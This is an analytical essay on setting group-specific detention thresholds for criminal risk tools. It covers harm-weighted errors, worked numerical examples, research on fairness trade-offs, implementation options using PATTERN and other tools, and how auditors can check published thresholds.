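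Russell recommends consulting leaders, front-line staff and people from the communities most affected. This can reveal harms that officials have missed, but it is unlikely to produce a specific weight. A survey can produce one, but its respondents aren't accountable for the consequences. The most defensible arrangement is probably for a legislature to set the weight of a false negative and say whose harms count, and for a commission to update the factual estimates within those rules. Legislatures can panic after a notorious crime, as New Jersey's change to its tool suggests, so the law should require them to give a reason for any change to the ratio.

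The body should then publish the ratio and say which error counts for more, because a reader could easily take Philadelphia's 10 for its opposite. It should also publish the harms it counted, the studies or surveys behind them, the range of uncertainty, and any adjustment for staff or jail space. An outsider who disagreed with one number could then replace it and work out the new threshold.

A review date matters because the harms will change, and the policy itself may change them. Philadelphia replaced its live model twice in under three years and allowed the high-risk group to grow each time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a more general reason for review, using a model of lending. A lender and its applicants agree on a balance between profit and fairness using past data, and the loans then change people's credit scores. After that,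 a fairer policy can turn out to be better for both sides than the one they agreed on.

They also found that a lender that judges itself by the cost of its false positives and false negatives can appear to improve because applicants have become less creditworthy. A bail court could make the same mistake. If needless detention makes people lose their jobs and become more likely to offend, more of the people the court flags next time will be rearrested after release, and its flags will look more accurate. A review should therefore re-estimate the harms, not just check whether the error counts have fallen. Some events, such as a sentencing reform that removes a group's extra penalty, should trigger a review before its scheduled date.

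## What would happen to crime, detention and racial gaps?

Once a public body has chosen its thresholds (0.33 for group A and 0.40 for group B in the worked example), it can calculate the effects of the change. These depend on how many people have a risk between the two thresholds, which the body cannot work out from the weights alone.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants with accurate scores, detention prevents any offense the detained person would have committed, and judges follow the thresholds. In practice, judges often depart from recommendations.

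| Risk of reoffending | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 250 |
| 20% | 250 | 250 |
| 36% | 150 | 200 |
| 42% | 100 | 150 |
| 60% | 100 | 150 |

If the court released everyone, 246 members of A and 300 members of B would reoffend.

### Two hundred releases

With a threshold of 33 percent for everyone, the court detains all defendants whose risk is 36 percent or more. Raising B's threshold to 40 percent frees the 200 members of B whose risk is 36 percent. Of these, 128 commit no offense, and 72 commit an offense that detention would have prevented.

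| | A at 0.33 | B at 0.33 | B at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 350 | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 194 | 275 | 147 |
| False negatives | 90 | 75 | 147 |
| False positive rate | 25.7% | 39.3% | 21.0% |
| False negative rate | 36.6% | 25.0% | 49.0% |
| Weighted harm | 561 | 775 | 735 |

In the last row, a false positive counts as 1.5 units of harm in A and 2 in B, and a false negative counts as 3 in both. The releases prevent 256 units of harm from false positives and add 216 from false negatives, so the total harm from errors in B falls by 40 units, or about 5 percent. This reduction depends on the extra half unit assigned to false positives in B. At 1.5 units each, the same releases would prevent only 192 units, and the total would rise by 24.

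B's false positive rate drops from well above A's to below it, so the racial gap reverses. Equalizing the rates would have required freeing only about 148 of the 200, chosen by lottery because all 200 have the same risk. Detention rates reverse too. The court used to detain 50 percent of B and 35 percent of A, and now detains 30 percent of B, although B still has the higher base rate. A body that adopted harm weights to close a gap might not expect them to reverse it.

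A threshold of 0.33 for everyone is also a poor benchmark, because it applies A's weights to B. A court that wanted a single threshold but counted the harm in B properly would set it a little higher. The next table compares the totals across both groups under that policy and three others.

| Policy | Detained | False positives | False negatives | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 for both | 850 | 469 | 165 | 1,336 |
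| 0.33 for A, 0.40 for B | 650 | 341 | 237 | 1,296 |
| 0.40 for both | 500 | 245 | 291 | 1,314 |
| 0.40 for B, with A filling the empty cells | 850 | 501 | 197 | 1,416 |

Raising the threshold to 0.40 for both groups achieves 22 of the 40 units. It also leads to 54 more offenses than the group-specific policy, because it frees 150 members of A as well. A threshold by race would almost certainly be unlawful in the United States, but in this example ruling it out loses at most 18 units, the difference between the two policies.

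In the last row, the court still keeps 850 people in jail. To replace the 200 it has freed, it must detain 200 members of A who have a 20 percent risk, 160 of whom would have done no harm. Weighted harm ends up 80 units higher than at the start. Raising the threshold for one group therefore reduces weighted harm only if the court detains fewer people.

### Who suffers the 72 offenses?

The 3 units for a false negative are an average over all victims. Corbett-Davies and Goel, like Huq, assume that most violent crime is between people of the same race, though the study they cite dates from 1987. If a community bears both the costs and the benefits of detaining its members, and these are about the same from person to person, then the threshold that is best for society is also best for each community. Nobody would then have to choose between protecting defendants in B and protecting victims in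 A.

Now suppose that all 72 victims belong to B and that crime does a third more harm there, so that each false negative does 4 units of harm. The offenses then do 288 units of harm and the releases prevent 256, for a net increase of 32 units, so B's threshold should return to 0.33. The gain disappears once a false negative does 3.56 units of harm, about a fifth more than in A.

If only some of the victims belong to B, the answer lies in between. Hellman cites a federal figure that 51 percent of violent victimizations were between people of the same racial or ethnic group. With that share, the average missed offense counts as 3.51 units, and the releases have a total net benefit of about 3 units, which is almost nothing.

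The split also affects who gains. Members of B avoid 256 units of needless detention and suffer about 147 units of crime, so B is better off by 109. People outside B suffer the other 106 units of crime. Someone applying Huq's test, which counts only B's interests, would see a large benefit and might raise B's threshold further, but the harm to people outside B offsets nearly all of that benefit. This is a practical reason to settle whose interests count before setting the weights.

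The 51 percent figure is an average over all groups and all violent crimes, and the harm per offense in B is invented. A court would need local figures on the victims of people on release, by type of offense. If it counted the extra harm to defendants in B but used a general average for victims, its calculation would be biased toward release.

### Equal rates in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated the effects of several fairness rules on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County. They counted defendants as dangerous if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. They used their own model instead of COMPAS scores, training it on every available fact except race, and it predicted slightly better than COMPAS. Adding race did not improve its predictions.

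Every simulated court detained 30 percent of defendants, the share whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. A court with a uniform threshold detained 39 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 31 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. The researchers found the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while satisfying each fairness rule, and compared the results with those of the uniform threshold.

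| Rule | Detainees whom a uniform threshold would release | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The court with equal false positive rates would still detain 300 of every 1,000 defendants. But 42 of those 300 would have gone free under a uniform threshold, and 42 riskier people would be released in their place. The 7 percent rise is in crime by released defendants, who commit only part of the county's crime.

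These figures do not measure how weighting false positives by harm would affect crime. None of the three rules considers how much harm a detention does, and all of them hold the number of detainees fixed. When the court raises the threshold for Black defendants, it therefore has to lower the threshold for white defendants, like the court in the invented example that fills its empty cells from group A. Harm weights would instead shrink the jail population, so crime by released defendants would probably rise more than it does when the court refills the cells. The simulation still shows that the trade-off exists in real data and that a modest change in who is detained noticeably affects violent crime.

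Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation relies on arrests and covers only immediate costs and benefits, so it misses any later effects of detaining fewer people from one community. They suggest ways to reduce wrongful detention while keeping a uniform threshold, such as collecting better data or raising the threshold for everyone.

### Is the loss of accuracy real?

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reject the idea that fairness leads to more crime. They trained a model on COMPAS data and made two adjusted versions. One had to flag roughly equal shares of Black people and others (demographic parity). The other aimed for equal false positive and false negative rates across the two groups (equalized odds). They then compared each version's flags with two years of arrest records for 1,244 people.

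One passage in the paper defines a "positive" as a high-risk label, but the conclusion uses "false *negative*" for a harmless person wrongly labeled high risk. The data fit the conclusion's usage, which implies that 42 percent of the Black people and 29 percent of the others had a new arrest, close to Barenstein's corrected figures of 43 and 30 percent. The other definition would imply 58 and 71 percent. In the results below, a false positive is a harmless person wrongly labeled high risk.

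| | Before demographic parity | After | Before equalized odds | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| False positives, Black | 63 | 2 | 96 | 27 |
| False positives, others | 27 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| False negatives, Black | 107 | 250 | 62 | 133 |
| False negatives, others | 124 | 171 | 89 | 128 |

The version with demographic parity has almost no false positives because it flags almost nobody. Any rule that releases everyone treats all groups equally, so we can learn little from this result about what is lost by making a model fairer. Of the 277 people the model stopped flagging, 190 were arrested again and 87 were not. If arrests are a fair measure, that exchange is worthwhile only if a false positive is at least 2.2 times as bad as a false negative.

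The equalized-odds version, a more useful test, flags about half as many people as the unadjusted model, with 102 fewer false positives and 110 more false negatives. Because overall accuracy counts every error equally, it falls only from 76.5 to 75.9 percent, even though the number of missed reoffenders rises by 73 percent. Two policies with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in crime and detention, and the choice between them depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. People who think needless detention is slightly worse than a missed reoffender should prefer the adjusted model, whatever they think about race.

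Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would answer that these counts measure accuracy in predicting arrests, while the court cares about crime. They cite estimates that Black people make up about 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests. If the arrest data exaggerate Black defendants' risk, a fairness constraint that lowers their flag rate may correct the error. They claim that the constraint does not reduce safety as long as the correction is no larger than the bias in the data, and they accept that the correction could be too large.

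The condition is reasonable, but their models do not show that it holds. Neither fairness rule takes the size of the bias as an input, so the correction need not match it. Bias against Black people also cannot explain the changes for everyone else. After the adjustment, the demographic-parity model flagged 9 people in the other group, down from 82, and missed 47 more of that group's reoffenders. A correction for biased arrests would lower the risk estimates of Black defendants relative to others, but it would not remove nearly all the flags in both groups.

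The critique applies more strongly to simulations that predict any arrest than to the Broward simulation, which counted only violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai believe that arrests for violent crime are biased too, but their clearest evidence is about drugs.

They also cite the finding that several models can usually predict an outcome equally well while differing in how they treat groups, so a court could switch to a less discriminatory model without losing accuracy. This is compatible with the 2017 proof that a uniform threshold is best, because the proof compares thresholds on a single score, whereas they propose changing the score. The finding is a good reason to look for a better score before adjusting any threshold.

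The same point about arrests applies to harm weights, because arrests affect the score. Suppose that the 200 members of B scored at 36 percent have a true risk of 30 percent, because police arrest members of B more readily. Then 140 of them are harmless, and releasing all 200 reduces total harm even with A's weights, since it prevents 210 units of harm and causes 180. With corrected scores, they would fall below a uniform threshold of 0.33 and be released.

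### If the rule changes who offends

The counts so far assume that a threshold affects who is in jail but not who decides to commit a crime. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*. In their model, people weigh the gain from a crime against the gain from an honest alternative and the chance of punishment. A court then sees imperfect evidence of what each person did and punishes people when the evidence against them is strong enough.

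Deterrence depends on the gap between a person's chance of punishment if they offend and their chance if they don't. Suppose that punishment is as bad as losing 10 units, and that the court punishes 80 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent. Committing a crime then adds 60 percentage points to the chance of punishment, an expected loss of 6 units. If the court becomes stricter and punishes 90 percent of the guilty but 40 percent of the innocent, the chance of punishment rises more for the innocent than for the guilty, so the gap shrinks to 50 points and the expected loss to 5 units. Anyone who stands to gain between 5 and 6 units from a crime will now commit it.

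Jung and colleagues prove that the court minimizes crime by punishing whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a guilty person than from an innocent one. That standard of evidence is the same for every group, so the false positive and false negative rates are too. The risk thresholds differ because evidence at the cutoff is equally likely to come from a guilty or an innocent person, which leaves the probability of guilt equal to the group's crime rate. If 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of another commit crimes, the thresholds are 10 and 20 percent. A uniform risk threshold would let the court punish members of the higher-crime group on weaker evidence. Innocent members of that group would be punished partly for what others did, and would have less reason to avoid crime.

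This argument for error-rate parity does not depend on fairness, and it contradicts the claim that a uniform threshold always prevents the most crime. But it lends little support to weighting false positives by harm. In the model, harsher penalties deter crime, so all else equal, a group that faces them commits less crime and ends up with a lower risk threshold. This is the opposite of what the argument from unequal harm implies. The court in the model also considers only crime, not the harm that wrongful punishment does to innocent people.

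If police decide whom to investigate and try to maximize successful searches, the best rule still equalizes error rates among the people they investigate. This result generally fails if the evidence is more reliable for one group than for another, which is likely where police records cover some neighborhoods more thoroughly.

The model fits bail poorly because it assumes that the evidence depends on a choice the person has just made, whereas a bail score mostly reflects age and past record, which a defendant can no longer change. Treating the invented scores as the model's evidence still shows how the two concerns interact. Raising B's threshold from 0.33 to 0.40 weakens deterrence, because it narrows the gap between its detention rates for reoffenders and harmless people from 36 to 30 percentage points. If detention harms a member of B by 2 units and a member of A by 1.5, the expected penalty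 for offending falls from 0.71 to 0.60 units in B, compared with 0.57 in A. B's members would therefore still face slightly stronger deterrence than A's, because their later penalties are harsher.

In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model officials who can change the consequences of a decision as well as the rule for making it. Chouldechova's conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable flags arises only when base rates differ. If people respond to incentives, officials can try to equalize the base rates. In the proof, officials first add some randomness to decisions so that error rates match across groups, then adjust the stakes for each group until the same share of each obeys the law.

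The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. In one example, half of one group would comply without any incentive, but only 16 percent of the other would, because compliance is harder throughout that group. Both groups reach 50 percent compliance only if the second has more at stake. In another example, the difficulty of complying varies more widely within one group, and identical stakes bring both groups to 84 percent compliance. In a third, identical stakes equalize the groups only by rewarding people who break the rule, and compliance falls to 16 percent in both.

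Officials could raise the stakes by rewarding people who are not flagged, for example with help finding work, or by punishing flagged people more. The second method would deliberately impose harsher penalties on the disadvantaged group, which is the inequality that a higher threshold is supposed to offset. Penn and Patty recommend neither method and present their construction as a proof of what is possible.

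They also say that the model suits ongoing choices, such as paying taxes, but not past behavior, such as a criminal record. Probation fits the model better than bail does, because people under supervision decide each week whether to keep appointments and follow the rules. North Carolina's reform reduced the penalties for breaking technical rules, and the gap in reoffending between Black and white probationers hardly changed. This is weak evidence that people respond little to incentives, because the reform did not change the penalty for new crimes.

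## How would group-specific thresholds be put into practice?

In the worked example, group B's threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.40, so 200 of its members with a 36 percent risk go free. An agency could get this result in several ways, which differ in the data they require and the information judges receive. In the United States, a threshold that depends on race would almost certainly be unlawful, but the same methods work for lawful groupings, such as first and repeat arrests.

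| Method | What it needs | What the judge sees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds on one score | Past outcomes in each group and a record of each defendant's group | The estimated risk, and a flag that depends on the group | The score is miscalibrated, or judges ignore the flag |
| Weighting errors during training | Group labels on past cases, and weights fixed in advance | Usually only a flag | The output is no longer a probability, and the weight may reach the wrong people |
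| Separate models | Many cases in every group | A score or level from the group's own scale | Small groups get unreliable models |
| Altered scores | A correction factor for each group | A risk figure that is not the best estimate | Judges reverse the change, or it misleads them |
| Weights from personal circumstances | Facts about each defendant, and studies of how they change the harm | The estimated risk and the estimated harm | Nobody can observe the harm that a release avoided |

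### Thresholds, training weights and altered scores

Setting a separate threshold for each group on a single score follows the formula most closely. The agency estimates everyone's risk with the same model and checks that, in each group, about 36 of every 100 people scored at 36 percent reoffend. It then compares each person's score with their group's threshold. A judge might read "36 percent risk, below the 40 percent threshold for group B". The method works badly with coarse scales. The PSA has six levels of risk, so moving the threshold from 33 to 40 percent changes no decisions unless one of those levels corresponds to a risk in that range.

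The agency could instead build the weights into the model. Most machine-learning software lets a programmer count some past cases more heavily than others. In the worked example, each harmless person would count as 1.5 cases in A and 2 in B, and each reoffender as 3 in either group. If the model can use group membership as an input, it should reach about the same decisions as separate thresholds would. But its output is no longer a probability. In group B, a true risk of p comes out as

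3p / (3p + 2(1 − p)),

so a member of B with a 40 percent risk scores 50 percent. A member of A with the same risk scores 57 percent. A judge who took either figure for the chance of reoffending would overestimate it, and every change in the weights would mean training the model again.

If the designers leave group membership out of the inputs, some of the protection meant for B goes to members of A, and some members of B don't get it. Suppose that B makes up 70 percent of the people with record X and 10 percent of those with record Y, and that everyone with either record has a 35 percent risk. The average weight of a false positive is then 1.85 for record X and 1.55 for record Y, which gives thresholds of 0.38 and 0.34. The model flags nobody with record X, although members of A would be flagged under their own threshold of 0.33. It flags everyone with record Y, although members of B would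 not be flagged under their own threshold of 0.40.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) describes a more elaborate training method in which the software finds the weights itself. In each round, it fits a model, measures every group's error rate and gives more weight to groups with too many errors. One version keeps each group's false positive rate below a chosen cap while making as few errors as possible overall. Unlike training a separate model for each group, this method allows a person to belong to several groups at once, such as Black people and women, and the finished model does not need race or sex as an input.

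However, these weights depend on how often errors happen in a group, not on how much harm each one does, so an agency that cares about harm would have to set the weights itself. A tool can also meet a cap on false positives without predicting anything, because a tool that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero. The method's mathematical guarantees apply to a random choice among the models from all the rounds, which would be a problem for courts because two defendants with identical files could get different flags by chance.

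If the agency lowers B's scores instead of raising B's threshold, judges who know about the change can correct for it, as Long objects. Suppose the single threshold is 33 percent and the agency multiplies B's scores by 5/6, so that a true risk of 36 percent appears as 30 percent. A judge who has read the policy can multiply 30 percent by 6/5, recover the 36 percent, and detain the defendant because that exceeds the threshold. The judge may not intend to defy the policy, since working out a defendant's real risk looks like ordinary care.

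A judge can disregard a separate threshold too, but would then be openly rejecting a rule about harm, and the agency could count how often that happens. The alteration probably could not be kept secret for long, because anyone who compared scores with outcomes would find that 36 percent of B members scored at 30 percent had reoffended. Long also notes that a miscalibrated score could have the same effect as the right group thresholds, but only by coincidence.

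### Weights for individuals

Stevenson's early figures for Philadelphia show how an agency might calculate weights from personal circumstances. Detention there added 17 percentage points to the chance of conviction for people on their first or second arrest, against 6.6 points for defendants in general. If detaining a harmless person does 1 unit of direct harm and a conviction does 4 more, a false positive does 1 + 0.17 × 4 = 1.68 units of harm to someone on a first or second arrest, and 1.26 to the average defendant. If a false negative does 3 units of harm, the thresholds for detention are 0.36 for the first group and 0.30 for the average defendant.

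The judge would see the estimates of risk and harm and could question either. But someone has to collect the facts, and a bail hearing of about a minute, as in Philadelphia, leaves a lawyer little time to show that the evidence is weak. Defendants would also have a reason to exaggerate circumstances such as how much their children depend on them. Arrest history is a safer input because courts already have it and defendants cannot easily change it. Using it would probably affect fewer decisions than one might expect from the gap between 0.30 and 0.36, because most people on a first arrest have low risk scores and would be released anyway.

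### Separate scales for men and women

PATTERN is a working example of separate models for men and women. GAO lists version 1.3, which the Justice Department introduced in May 2022, as the most recent. It has four scales, covering general and violent reoffending for each sex. Score sheets available from NACDL, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, show how the same record can lead to different risk levels. The table scores a man and a woman, both aged 28, on the general scales. Neither has a record of violence, escapes or prison misconduct, and neither has completed a prison program.

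| Item | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Age 26 to 29 | 28 | 24 |
| 7 to 9 criminal history points | 24 | 24 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −6 |
| No need for drug treatment | −6 | −9 |
| Total | 44 | 33 |
| Level | Medium (40 to 54) | Low (8 to 38) |

Prisoners get the higher of their general and violent levels. Both people in the example score low on the violent scale, so the man ends up at medium risk and the woman at low. If both are otherwise eligible, she can use her time credits toward early release in the ordinary way, while he has to petition the warden to use his. At the end of 2024, 83 percent of the women with a PATTERN level were at minimum or low risk, compared with 53 percent of the men, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026).

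These scales reflect differences in risk and do not give more weight to mistakes about women, and the outcomes of past prisoners mostly support this. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year. Within three years, 47 percent of the men and 31 percent of the women had been rearrested or returned to federal custody. But the rates for men and women at the same general risk level were similar: 31 percent of men and 34 percent of women at low risk, 59 and 56 percent at medium, and 78 and 70 percent at high. The separate cut points therefore come close to applying one probability threshold to both sexes.

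On the violent scales, 39 percent of the men labeled high risk had a new arrest for violence within three years, compared with 21 percent of the women. Women therefore got the label at a lower actual risk, as if a false positive did them less harm. The argument about mothers raising children alone would support the opposite. The practical effect was small, because the violent scale alone would have moved only 47 of the 5,157 women from the lower two levels to the higher two.

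### Race in PATTERN's reviews

PATTERN does not use race as an input, but its levels differ widely by race. At the end of 2024, 59 percent of Black prisoners were at medium or high risk, compared with 35 percent of white prisoners, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The First Step Act requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year, and the reviews check whether a score means the same thing for each racial and ethnic group. The counts published by the National Institute of Justice give these three-year rates of new arrest or return to custody for men on the general scale:

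| Level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

The National Institute of Justice found that Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest or return to custody, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. By this measure, a Native American man classified as low risk was about as likely to reoffend as a Black man classified as medium risk. On the violent scale, however, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence.

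The department has not responded with separate scales by race. In 2022 it moved the general cut points for all men and all women, which the National Institute of Justice credits with reducing the tool's racial impact. When the department introduced the current version, it conceded that the change would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues" (Connecticut Public, 2022). In its 2024 review, the National Institute of Justice describes the differences in prediction as its leading concern about PATTERN, but does not include race-specific scales or cut points among the possible remedies. It also hopes to predict new convictions instead of new arrests.

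Race-specific cut points that made each level represent the same risk for every race would be hard to defend politically. For Black men, they would have to be higher on the general scale and lower on the violent scale. They would also have to move many Native American men from low risk to medium, even though 58 percent of Native American prisoners were already rated medium or high in the 2024 figures.

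The ACLU's *PATTERN Public Comment* argues that nobody can settle whether the tool is fair until the department deals with the tool's errors, definition of recidivism and choice of inputs. The first annual review found mistakes in the scoring and coding, and the department had to rebuild the tool. Connecticut Public reported that such flaws had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category. A harm weight applied to those scores would have adjusted the threshold for people whose risk levels were already wrong.

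### Training on white defendants only

Another approach leaves the thresholds unchanged and tries to remove the effect of race from the prediction. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, trained a model on white defendants and then used it to score everyone, which is close to Yang and Dobbie's "minorities-as-whites" method. They had records of 300,000 people arraigned in a large metropolitan area, two-thirds of them Black. The model predicted whether each person would have no new arrest, a new arrest for a nonviolent crime, or a new arrest for a violent one. Police later arrested 7 percent of the white defendants and 11 percent of the Black defendants for a violent crime.

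Berk and Elzarka expected critics to object that police have more discretion over minor offenses, so they left out prior arrests for less serious crimes, along with all juvenile arrests. Officials had provisionally asked for all errors to count equally. The next table gives the results for people outside the training data, with error rates calculated from the published counts.

| Training data | Forecast to be violent (white / Black) | Wrongly forecast to be violent, among people with no new arrest (white / Black) | Correctly forecast, among people with a new violent arrest (white / Black) |
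|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12% / 12% | 9% / 9% | 25% / 27% |
| White defendants only | 9% / 16% | 7% / 12% | 23% / 28% |
| White defendants only, with violent arrests counted less | 3% / 5% | 2% / 4% | 9% / 9% |

Training on white defendants alone raised the false positive rate for Black defendants and lowered it for white defendants, creating a racial gap that the ordinary model did not have. Berk and Elzarka then tried to make up for possible over-policing by replacing each Black defendant's number of earlier arrests with its square root, so that nine arrests counted as three. This raised the share of Black defendants forecast to be violent to 21 percent. They suspect the increase came from using a model trained on the original counts to score transformed ones.

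Counting violent arrests less heavily in training narrowed the gap to 2 points, mainly by making violent forecasts rare. The model then missed more than 90 percent of the people who were later arrested for violence. Berk and Elzarka acknowledge that Black people would bear most of the harm from those misses, and they ask whether it is "fair to discount their deaths." The city had more than 351 homicides in 2018, and 92 percent of the victims were Black.

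Yang and Dobbie found that their similar method greatly reduced the detention of Black defendants in New York. The two results can both be right, because scoring everyone as white lowers a Black defendant's score only if white defendants with the same record are less likely to be rearrested. The opposite holds for PATTERN's general scale, so training that scale on white men would probably raise Black men's scores. An agency would have to test the method's effect on its own data before adopting it to protect Black defendants.

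### Whose record of race?

Every method except personal weights relies on someone's record of each person's group. ProPublica's analysis of Broward County used race as recorded by the sheriff's office. Its file of 7,214 people includes 377 marked "Other" and 18 marked Native American. PATTERN's reviewers sort prisoners into five groups that don't overlap, so a prisoner who is both Black and Hispanic counts in only one. These categories may be good enough for statistics, but group-specific thresholds would use them to determine whether someone goes to jail.

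The argument from unequal harm suggests which record of race to use for people of mixed background. If later penalties are harsher because prosecutors and judges treat people they see as Black more severely, the record should reflect how officials see the defendant, which may differ from how the defendant identifies. But if the extra harm comes from poverty or heavy policing of a neighborhood, appearance is a poor guide. Either way, a court settling a dispute about a defendant's race would need evidence about ancestry or looks, which few judges would want to hear.

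Thresholds for small groups are hard to set reliably because there are few cases to base them on. PATTERN's 2019 sample had only 96 Asian women. The general scale put 11 of them at medium or high risk, and 10 of those had a new arrest or returned to custody, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 59 percent to nearly 100 percent. Only one of the 96 had a new violent arrest, too few to set a violence threshold for Asian women. Combining training data from several groups helps, but Diana and colleagues show that the size of the smallest group still largely determines how much the error rate of the group with the highest error rate may differ between the training data and new cases.

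People could also gain by changing their recorded group, which is easier to misreport than arrest history. In the invented example, 150 members of A have a 36 percent risk, and each would go free if the court recorded them as members of B. If all 150 changed their recorded group, the policy's reduction in harm would shrink from 40 units to 22, and the policy would have the same effect as a threshold of 0.40 for everyone.

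### What judges do with the scores

A threshold changes who goes to jail only if judges act on it, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from Kentucky. A 2011 law there made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, but let judges override it. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants. Megan Stevenson found that the law increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

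Overrides like these would detain the people whom a higher threshold is meant to release. In the invented example, each of the 200 releases in B reduces harm by 0.2 units on average. If judges detained 60 of the 200 anyway, the benefit would drop from 40 units to 28. The loss would be smaller if judges overrode the recommendation only for defendants who were riskier than their scores indicated, for example because of a threat that the score did not include.

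Judges may also apply their own group weights. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received risk scores. They found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores but were systematically lenient toward young defendants, despite their high risk. This amounts to a higher threshold for the young. The judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

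Experiments with members of the public give mixed results on race. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020) asked 1,600 online workers to predict whether defendants from Broward County would reoffend. Workers who saw no information about race predicted reoffending 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for those who saw both a photograph and a racial label. Only women's predictions changed significantly, and women were less likely to predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones. By contrast, in an experiment by Green and Chen that Mallari and colleagues cite, people who used a risk tool tended to predict higher risk for Black defendants.

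Hiding a defendant's race does not remove the difference in error rates. When Mallari and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment without racial information, online workers wrongly predicted reoffending for 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 36 percent of the white defendants who did not. Online workers face no consequences for their answers, so these results are weak evidence of how judges would respond to a group threshold.

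### An order of work

An agency that wanted to use different thresholds for different groups should proceed in this order.

1. Check the score in each group. Staff should recalculate a sample of scores by hand, since PATTERN's early errors included misprints in its scoring tables, and then compare scores with outcomes group by group. They should correct any miscalibration before adding a weight for harm. The National Institute of Justice marks results as uncertain when any of the four outcomes has fewer than 30 people, which is a reasonable warning level.

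2. Apply the thresholds to the corrected scores. The agency should keep the original risk estimate visible, and record the ratio behind each threshold. If the tool has only a few levels, the agency should confirm that the new threshold changes some decisions.

3. Simulate the thresholds on past cases. This shows how many decisions would change. The simulation should give a range of results, based on different assumptions about what detained defendants would have done if released.

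4. Run a pilot in some courts, chosen at random. Judges should give a reason whenever they depart from the recommendation, and the agency should compare departures by race. It should also check that staff produce the scores on time. GAO found that federal prisons completed only about 75 percent of initial risk assessments within the required 28 days. The pilot should last long enough to show whether judges go back to their old habits.

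5. Publish the thresholds, the ratios behind them, the error rates in each group and the pilot's results, including how often judges departed from the recommendations. PATTERN's published score sheets let a prisoner or a lawyer check a score by adding up the points, and a defendant should be able to check a threshold as easily.

The pilot has to be large. In the invented example, releasing the 200 members of B reduces harm only if fewer than 80 of them reoffend. If their true risk is exactly 36 percent, the expected number is 72, but there is still about a 13 percent chance that 80 or more will reoffend. Distinguishing a 36 percent risk from a 40 percent risk with reasonable confidence would take about 1,200 releases, which could be years of cases for a small county.

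## How can an auditor check the weights and thresholds?

A small county may never collect data on 1,200 releases, but it can find out whether its software applies the published thresholds. An auditor should start there, because a software fault would invalidate every later test. The auditor should then check the score's accuracy near the threshold, the cost ratio that the decisions imply, and whether the later penalties that justified the weights still exist.

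### Did officials apply the published thresholds?

Dutch probation officers use a tool called OxRec to estimate whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within two years. It has one formula for people in prison and another for everyone else. In 2025 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security, a Dutch government watchdog, compared the program code with the published formulas. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk algorithm use", 2026), explains that the software had applied each formula to the wrong group since 2018. The code also had the wrong number for drug problems, 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

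The Inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers through the faulty version and the intended one. It estimated that about 21 percent of cases had the wrong risk category for general reoffending (14 percent too low and 7 percent too high), and about 6 percent had the wrong category for violent reoffending. It did not examine how much these errors had influenced probation officers' advice or judges' sentences.

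A court with group-specific thresholds could make the same mistake by swapping its groups. In the invented example, A's threshold should be 0.33 and B's 0.40. Swapping them would raise the total weighted harm from 1,296 units to 1,354, which is more than the 1,336 units under a single threshold of 0.33. A programmer could also invert the ratio of the error weights. Group B's false positives and false negatives are weighted two to three, and entering three to two would set B's threshold at 0.60 instead of 0.40.

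An auditor can draw a random sample of cases, recalculate each score from the original files with a separately written program, look up the threshold in force at the time, and compare the resulting flags with the recorded ones. If 21 percent of the categories are wrong, a sample of 20 cases has a 99 percent chance of including at least one error. The Dutch faults lasted seven years. OxRec's developer had tested the model on Dutch data, but that kind of study tests the published formula and cannot reveal a fault in the program that officials use.

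### Is the score accurate near the threshold?

Even with correct software, people in group B who score 40 percent may not reoffend 40 percent of the time. The usual measure of a tool's quality, the area under the curve (AUC), does not show whether they do, because it depends only on how the tool ranks people. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. If an agency halved every score in group B, the group's AUC would stay the same, even though nearly all its members would fall below the threshold. PATTERN's AUC is between 0.745 and 0.776 in the National Institute of Justice review, but the tool overpredicts general reoffending for Black men relative to white men.

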